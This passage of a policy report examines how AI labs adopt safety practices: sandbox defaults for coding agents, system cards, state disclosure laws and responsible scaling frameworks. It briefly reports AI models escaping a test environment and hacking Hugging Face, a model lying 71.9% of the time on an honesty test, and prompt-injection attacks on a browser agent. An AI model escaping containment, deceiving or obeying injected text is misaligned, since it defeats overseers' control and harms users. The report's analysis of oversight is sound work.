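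At the first level, the agent had full administrator rights, could write anywhere and could contact any address. At the second, it lost only its administrator rights. At the strictest level, which drew on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, the agent had even tighter rights, could write to only a few folders and could contact only 205 addresses, most of them adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them, so they discovered a limit only when something failed.

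The researchers also checked whether each task was still possible under the strictest policy, and 82 of the 89 were. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of these, but the researchers had to write new solutions that followed the policy for the other 32. The remaining seven tasks required something the policy forbade.

Under the strictest policy, success rates fell for all 12 pairings, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. These figures include the seven impossible tasks and the loss of administrator rights, so they may overstate the drawbacks of a strict default. The average results on the 82 possible tasks were as follows.

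| Restriction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 72.5% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| Strictest policy | 65.1% |

Losing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point fall. The network limit, the file limit and the tighter rights together account for the other 1.8, some of which could be chance. An agent on a developer's own machine normally runs without administrator rights anyway, so the 1.8-point figure is the better guide to the drop that closing the network would cause there.

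The losses were also concentrated in the tasks that needed a new approach. The success rate fell by 15.8 points on these 32 tasks, and their average cost rose to about 2.6 times the unrestricted level. On the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked, it fell by two points, which Davidovich and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. A strict default therefore has little effect on many tasks but makes a minority more expensive and less likely to succeed.

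Much of that expense came from agents working around a limit that nobody could lift. The researchers looked closely at two tasks on which the typical cost had roughly tripled, and found that the extra money had mostly gone to rebuilding tools from source code or hunting for substitute data. In Codex or Claude Code, a developer could have allowed the missing address in a few seconds. Products that let developers approve an address should lose less work than the study suggests, although developers would again have to answer a prompt for each approval.

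The study also supports a middle position on network access. The standard solutions to 36 tasks required downloads from a total of 30 addresses, only nine of which were on the list of allowed sites. Yet the list by itself made only one task impossible, because the agent could usually get an equivalent from an allowed site. Under Codex's default, an agent following the standard solutions would have to ask for network access in all 36 tasks. A list of common developer sites, like Cursor's, should require far fewer approvals than blocking the network completely.

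These results come from one benchmark, whose tasks may involve more downloading and system configuration than everyday programming. More importantly, Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the tasks and did not test how many attacks they would stop.

### Defences that researchers rarely compare

A company choosing a default needs both halves of that comparison, but there is little research on the second. Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers on keeping agents' actions safe in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and sorted them into 17 categories. Only one paper was mainly about controlling network access. It proposed two firewalls that filter the messages agents exchange and the detail they give away, which is quite different from a list of allowed websites.

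The count probably understates the work on networks, because Rashidi put each paper in a single category. One of the five papers on isolation, for example, describes a sandbox for browser agents that works by controlling web requests.

The lack of comparisons is a bigger problem. Besides the five isolation papers, Rashidi found six on access control, which decides what an agent has permission to do. Each paper reports tests of its own defence against its own choice of attacks, and none compares the two kinds of defence on a shared test. OpenAI's engineers couldn't use these papers to learn whether a closed network prevents more harm than an automatic reviewer, or how much the two prevent together. Companies have had to set their defaults largely from their own experience, which makes it less surprising that they disagree.

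### Whether rivals use the published code

Anthropic published the code for its sandbox in October 2025 and urged other AI companies to consider using it. If network limits spread unevenly mainly because they take work to build, the free code should have helped them spread.

Among the products in the table, only Claude Code is documented as using the package. Codex and Cursor rely on some of the same underlying tools, such as Seatbelt, but each company describes its own way of applying them. Anthropic's package was also of little use for Windows, the hardest part, because Claude Code's sandbox, which is built on it, doesn't run directly there. OpenAI had to build a Windows sandbox from scratch.

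There is better evidence that companies reuse whole agents. The command-line agent from Tabnine, a maker of coding assistants, turns on its sandbox with the same flag as Google's Gemini CLI. It also shares the "SEATBELT_PROFILE" setting and at least one profile name, "strict-proxied", so Tabnine probably started from Google's published code. A company that builds on another's agent inherits its defaults unless it changes them, and Google's default macOS profile allows network access.

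Another advantage of published code is that outsiders can inspect it, which Anthropic cites as a benefit of releasing its sandbox. Its experience with Cowork shows why inspection matters. The established parts of the containment system held up well, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. If several companies shared one proxy, more people would look for its flaws and a single repair could protect all their users, though an undiscovered flaw would also expose all of them.

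Even with a perfect shared package, each company would have to decide whether the sandbox is on by default and which addresses it allows. Anthropic has had working code on macOS and Linux for more than a year and still leaves that decision to the user.

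## System cards before and after disclosure laws

Unlike a sandbox, a system card can't break the software on a user's laptop. If inconvenience to users were the main reason safeguards fail to spread, system cards should have spread much further than sandboxes.

American companies published system cards voluntarily until 1 January 2026, when a California law began requiring a similar document for the most powerful models. We can therefore compare the practice before and after it became mandatory.

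### From model cards to system cards

In 2018 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should publish a short "model card" with it. The card would explain what the model was for and report its accuracy separately for different groups of people. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. A single accuracy figure for that model could hide poor results for one age group.

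Members of that team later moved to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the site then built a model card into its format for shared models. The sections on bias, risks and limitations remained optional.

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. It discussed dangers such as the model helping people with weapons and cyberattacks, described how outside experts had looked for them, and explained what OpenAI had changed before release. Other leading labs published similar documents, calling them either system cards or model cards.

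In July 2023, four months after OpenAI's card, several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Copying is a natural explanation for the spread of system cards, but after that promise it is hard to tell whether companies were imitating one another or trying to keep their word to a government.

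### Two missing cards in 2025

Google was one of the companies that made the White House promise. It agreed that its reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

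In late March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a card. It told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July with no public safety report. It had not joined the White House promise, but in Seoul it had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI didn't answer questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI published a card on 20 August, about six weeks after the release.

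In both cases critics complained, nobody imposed a penalty, and the company eventually published. The norm seems to have been strong enough to get a card published, but not to hold up a launch. The delay matters because people need a card most in the first weeks, when they are deciding whether to rely on a model. Users of Grok 4, for example, discovered for themselves that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

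The lapses extended beyond the two companies. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research agent weeks after releasing it, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed growing pressure to be first. The Trump administration had also eased political pressure by rescinding its predecessor's executive order on AI and promising lighter regulation. Both explanations fit the timing, and neither depends on users finding the cards inconvenient.

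### Nearly every model has a card, but few agents do

Cards appear to be almost universal among openly shared models, but not all of them address safety. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card. Developers can fill in a template without being persuaded that safety matters. Only 376 of the models had fields specifically about safety, and some of those fields contained little more than a warning that the model "may generate harmful content".

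The amount of safety information varied by developer. Meta and Google tended to include many safety-related terms, while Alibaba's Qwen models had few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its documentation covered governance. If downloaders rewarded good documentation, we would expect popular models to have more of it. Counting keywords is crude because a long list of stock warnings scores higher than one precise test result, but the counts give no sign that competition for users improves cards.

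Few prominent agents, however, had their own system cards at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 of them and asked the developers for corrections. Only four had a system card of their own: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Most of the other agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and their makers could cite that model's card. But a buyer can't learn from such a card which files the finished agent can read or whether it asks before spending money, and rival products differ most in these settings.

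Once given a task, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries on without asking the user for approval. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack it through prompt injection, yet Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself and no sign of outside testing.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as test results and known incidents, for each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers had published capability test scores for nine agents and had disclosed no internal safety results for 25. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, so these figures measure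 only disclosure.

### A falling transparency score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, not far above the 2023 average of 37.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators and set a higher bar for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5.

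The 2024 score may also have been unusually high. That year every company on the index submitted its own report, often with information it had never published before. In 2025 six companies didn't submit one, so the researchers compiled those companies' information themselves.

Even so, some companies became less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by five, though the new indicators make it impossible to know how much each company's behaviour changed.

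The index is also much broader than a system card. Only ten of its indicators are in the groups on risks and model safeguards, and many of the others cover topics such as training data, energy and how people use the model. Wan and colleagues' findings about evaluations are more relevant. Companies usually published results but seldom explained their methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a good score could partly reflect answers the model had already seen.

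The five companies on the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, imitation will raise a company's disclosure to its rivals' level but no further.

### What the new laws require

The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. According to a passage of the law quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, major developers have made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. The passage explains that legislation was needed because not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. In effect, the law requires a practice that the companies had already begun.

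Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings. A system card with the required information is enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

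New York passed its RAISE Act in late 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. KPMG describes all three state laws as similar, except that Illinois also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only when doing so would help assess or reduce serious risks.

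| Rule | What companies publish | What they report to the authorities | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report with each frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, and regular assessments of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety protocols, including risk assessments | Serious incidents | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
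| Illinois's law | Safety protocols, including risk assessments | Serious incidents | Enacted, with annual outside audits for large developers |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed | Full safety frameworks and model reports | Published July 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 |

The reports on internal use fill a gap in the voluntary practice. A company usually publishes a card when it releases a model, so a model used only by its own staff may never get one. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little guidance on what the reports should contain, and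 proposes that they cover the model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and oversight.

The laws require much less disclosure about the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU's strictest duties apply above 10²⁵. A company that builds a browser agent on someone else's model will usually fall outside SB 53. The developer of the underlying model has to publish a report, but buyers may still learn nothing about the agent's own defaults. Most of the smaller models on Hugging Face are also exempt.

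### Complaints moved from timing to content

OpenAI's releases are the best documented under SB 53 because the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has repeatedly accused the company of breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported the first accusation in February. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk, apparently without the safeguards against deceptive or disobedient behaviour that its own framework required at that level.

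OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. The report was therefore on time, but OpenAI had used it to narrow an earlier promise.

The second dispute is about missing information. In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy written for the new regulations. It committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

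*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the framework's highest rating. According to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. That omission matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

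OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

| Release | When the card appeared | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, early 2025 | Weeks later | Late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | About three weeks later | Late |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About six weeks later | Missing at launch |
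| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | With the model | Safeguards didn't match the framework |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | By mid-September at the latest | No risk tiers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Within two weeks | No risk tiers |

In 2025, critics complained mainly about missing or late cards, while in 2026 they complained about whether a company had done what it promised. We would hope to see this change if the law were working, since critics can check a card's content only once the card exists. The law also gave the Midas Project a reason to check, because a broken promise can now cost a company up to $1 million per violation.

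However, the comparison can't show that the law improved timing. The releases compared all attracted criticism, so they aren't a representative sample, and all three from 2026 are OpenAI's. OpenAI often published system cards promptly before the law required it, as it did with GPT-5 in August 2025. New releases from Google and xAI would be a better test, because both had failed to publish cards by launch when doing so was voluntary. Models also became more dangerous between the two years, which gave companies other reasons to publish.

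Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing each company's last few system cards from before 2026 with its first few since. They would record how long after launch each card was published, then remove the dates and have people score each card for the dangers tested, the results given and the outside testers named. If cards improved at companies covered by SB 53 but not at smaller developers outside it, the law would be a likely cause.

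### Promotional cards

Staufer and colleagues describe current disclosure as a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish reassuring principles but release evidence selectively. Each company decides which tests to run, how to describe the results and when to publish them, so system cards probably sometimes serve as advertising.

OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra makes the model look unsafe to customers, but also extraordinarily capable, so it seems to be weak evidence of candour. A result that makes a product look both unsafe and unimpressive, such as a safeguard that often failed, would be better evidence.

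Standard headings can make system cards formulaic, but they also make omissions easier to spot. The Midas Project could identify the missing ratings because OpenAI had named four dangers in its framework and promised to rate each one. If OpenAI had promised only to "assess serious risks", the Midas Project would have had nothing definite to look for.

Readers can't detect a false or flattering result this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaints fit that description, since it is an outside group and found the discrepancies by comparing public documents.

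### Whether a legal minimum becomes the maximum

Once a law sets a minimum for disclosure, companies that used to compete to publish the most thorough system card might publish only the minimum. SB 53 also gives large developers a reason to promise less, because it holds each one to the framework it wrote for itself. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If two companies both fail to rate their models for loss of control, only the one that promised to do so has broken its own rules.

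The minimum is also lower than the one California once considered. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the later law requires less in transparency reports and frameworks, and omits requirements to disclose testing.

So far there is little sign that companies have cut their system cards to the legal minimum. OpenAI's 2026 cards still include evaluations under its older framework. But the voluntary standard was already slipping before the law, as the late cards of 2025 show, so even a modest minimum may have been better than none.

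Legislators can also raise the minimum, as Illinois did by adding audits. In August 2026, after its own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI may have had several motives, but a company that expects to disclose more anyway has good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

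Supporters of SB 53 accept that it is only a beginning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) argues that the law should produce evidence to guide later policy, and that California needs a stronger system for checking what companies report.

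Audits like those in Illinois could do some of that checking, depending on how much the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge that the best current assessments of AI companies reach only the lowest, at which outsiders rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor at that level would probably notice that a promised risk tier was missing, but would need access to internal records to find out whether the company had left an unfavourable test out of its card.

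## How a safety practice gets adopted at AI labs

A safety framework, unlike a system card, can commit a company to delaying a model's release for months. Delay is a far greater burden on a lab than a trust dialog or a system card, so frameworks are a harder test of what persuades rivals to adopt a precaution.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

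Copying probably played a part. Anthropic says it wanted to give other companies a framework to draw on, and the next two frameworks have the same basic structure, though each company invented its own names for the levels of danger. But the British government was asking AI companies for policies like these in autumn 2023, before its summit at Bletchley Park, so it's impossible to tell from the dates how much was copying and how much was political pressure.

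The next wave of frameworks followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish them by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds for severe risks and describe what the company would do if it reached those thresholds. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. More than half had announced theirs in 2025.

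Anthropic's example had been public for about 17 months by the Seoul deadline, but at most four other companies had followed it before 2025. A shared promise with a deadline therefore seems to have led more companies to act than the example did. Even so, six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, are missing from the list.

A higher count in 2026 would say less about voluntary adoption, because SB 53 now makes frameworks compulsory for large developers.

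### Which parts spread and which parts bind

Of the test's four parts, presence is the easiest for frameworks to pass. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks commonly include tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds that trigger stronger protection, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

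A framework passes on first launch if the company applies it before releasing a model to the public. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said Google had done additional ones. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. Google may well have tested the update properly, but it had not published any new results when the update came out.

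The strength of a safety framework depends on whether its thresholds stop releases. xAI's framework of August 2025 set an unusually clear threshold. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI published the score in the model's card, but argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, because it takes actions.

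xAI's next example is ambiguous. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but evidently means the rate of lying.) The threshold may have pushed xAI to improve the model, or xAI may have worked on the score until it passed. Either way, a model that lies 49% of the time on the test is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time.

Most thresholds are so vague that a company can cross one without anyone outside being able to show it. Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks don't explicitly connect a capability to the harm it could cause, and that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

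Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history, so it best shows whether safety commitments last after a lab adopts them. The company publishes each version with a list of changes, several of which loosened an earlier commitment.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Doubled the longest gap between full evaluations, from three months to six | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them |
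| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must stop | The dangers at that level don't depend on a few employees stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | A lone pause could leave the least careful companies in front |

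Some of these reasons are good. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and a better test every six months may be worth more than a poor one every three. The company also tightened the policy in places, adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and, in April 2026, giving the trust that helps oversee the company the power to approve outside reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the February rewrite didn't lower any protection already in place. Anthropic did give up its commitment about future models, which was the part of the policy most likely to make it lose a lead.

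### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but the commitment did not otherwise depend on what competitors did.

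Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the second list it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix then sets out what Anthropic promises in three situations:

1. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
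2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
3. If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it "will make a significant effort to meet or exceed" that standard, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

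When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions it set, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

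An example shows why both companies want such clauses. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each have a new model that could help attackers. Each can release its model at once or wait three months to build safeguards. The numbers measure how well each lab does, counting both its profits and its interest in avoiding a disaster.

| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
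| Alder releases | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch waits, Alder gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If Birch releases, Alder gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Alder does better by releasing in both cases, and so does Birch. They both release and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited.

Alder gets nothing if it promises unconditionally to wait and Birch releases, so it is safer for Alder to promise to wait only as long as Birch does. If both labs make this conditional promise, and each can see what the other is doing, Birch can no longer get 4 by releasing, because Alder will release too. Each lab now gets 3 for waiting or 1 for releasing, so both wait.

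That result depends on each lab being able to check the other's safeguards. A release is public, but weak safeguards are hard to see from outside. Suppose Birch pretends to wait while skimping on its safeguards. It gets 4 if Alder doesn't notice and 1 if Alder finds out and responds in kind. If Alder detects the cheating with probability *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 3 only if *q* is above one third. If the chance of detection is one in five, cheating is worth 3.4, and the agreement fails even though both labs wanted it.

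The example also assumes that Alder achieves nothing by waiting alone. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it argues that after a lone pause "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The assumption is reasonable if the labs' models are equally dangerous. But if Alder's model is much more capable, most of the danger comes from Alder, and holding its model back would make everyone safer. Anthropic recognises this exception by promising to delay when it has a clear lead, though it decides for itself whether it has one.

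Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But when a company can be penalized for an honest test result, its tests can become less trustworthy, and a looser rule might produce better information.

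Critics answer that Anthropic should have made the promise conditional from the start if that was what it meant. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any lab's safety promises. That loss of trust matters in the example of Alder and Birch because a conditional promise works only if the other lab believes it.

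### A threshold crossed in November 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's new policy concerns AI that accelerates AI research enough to double the pace of progress. On 9 November, the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card stating that the model probably hadn't met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing from the next day in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

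Once the threshold is met, the 2026 policy calls for ambitious security work, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It calls for a pause only in the situations described in the appendix.

Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A company can therefore pause even after dropping its promise to do so. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted this from the policy, so rivals couldn't have planned a joint slowdown around it.

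METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its findings. Conditional promises depend on broken promises being detected, and reviews like this make detection more likely.

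### Levers open to an advocate

Someone who wants a lab to adopt a safety practice can push for it in at least six ways. These address different obstacles, so the best one depends on why the lab hasn't already adopted the practice.

| Lever | Best documented case | Practices it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a measurement of the old default | Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, published when auto mode replaced prompts | Protections whose failures are easy to count |
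| Release working code | Tabnine's apparent reuse of Google's agent, including its sandbox | Protections that are hard to build |
| Lower the cost to users | Automatic reviewers, which five companies offered by late 2026 | Settings that interrupt people |
| Secure a joint commitment | The Seoul promises of 2024 | Public steps with a deadline |
| Persuade a large customer | None known for a safety framework | Settings an administrator can lock or a buyer can test |
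| Seek a law | California's SB 53 | Costly practices that outsiders can check |

The tester experiment is an imperfect model for outsiders because the company that measured the old default had already built its replacement. A measurement is likely to have less effect on a company that has no better default ready. A company may also aim for the published number instead of the safety it represents, as xAI's score of 49% shows. Advocates can reduce that risk by changing the test cases regularly and having someone other than the company run them.

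Published code removes an engineering obstacle, though no rival is known to have adopted the sandbox Anthropic published. Code would hardly help a company adopt a safety framework. Other companies could copy the text of Anthropic's policy from the first day, but the prospect of having to obey it presumably deterred them.

Users don't pay for a framework, so lowering their costs won't help it get adopted. Lowering the company's costs might. Anthropic's promise to try to match a better safeguard applies only if the safeguard is affordable, so an advocate would need to show that it is. Suppose Google published a cheaper way to detect an employee copying a model's weights. An advocate could send Anthropic the test results and the cost, and ask for a public answer under that promise. No one is known to have tried this.

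*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes related pressure through hiring. When a recruit says that a responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. This is the professional route in DiMaggio and Powell's theory, and it could work for practices that customers never see. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so the claim is hard to check. This kind of pressure also works best when researchers are scarce and have several offers.

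Joint commitments are better at getting companies to produce documents by a deadline than at getting them to do expensive work that outsiders can't see. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Advocates negotiating a joint commitment should therefore ask for something outsiders can verify, such as a named reviewer's report before each release, rather than a general promise of strong security.

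No large customer is known to have made a lab write a framework or keep to one. A bank can test whether an agent opens a hostile folder safely, but it has no good way to test whether a lab would pause. Audits of AI suppliers, which Brundage and colleagues want governments to require, could partly fill that gap.

Of the six levers, only a law can penalise a company for going back on a commitment, though companies can respond by promising less. Gallagher notes that Anthropic wrote a thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 instead of submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A law that enforces whatever a company writes therefore suits practices for which legislators can specify a minimum, such as testing for a named danger or admitting an auditor.

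Advocates can also use the levers in sequence, as the case of embedded evaluators suggests. These are outside experts who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed them on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for others. On 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that, according to Amodei, recommended similar steps across the industry. In November Amodei asked for a law. Anthropic's early commitment showed that at least one lab considered the practice workable, and the accord gave rivals a reason to follow. Because the accord is voluntary, it is not yet clear how much access the other labs will allow.

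### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

In his November essay, Amodei proposes that Congress legislate on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of frontier development. Under two of the more demanding proposals, reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a training run or a release. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

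The Alder and Birch example illustrates the argument for legislation. If a lab that releases early must pay a penalty larger than 1, waiting becomes the better choice whatever its rival does, and neither lab has to trust the other. If each unit stood for $100 million, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too small to change either lab's choice. Other labs appear to see the problem similarly. On the day Amodei published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits, under which each lab would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

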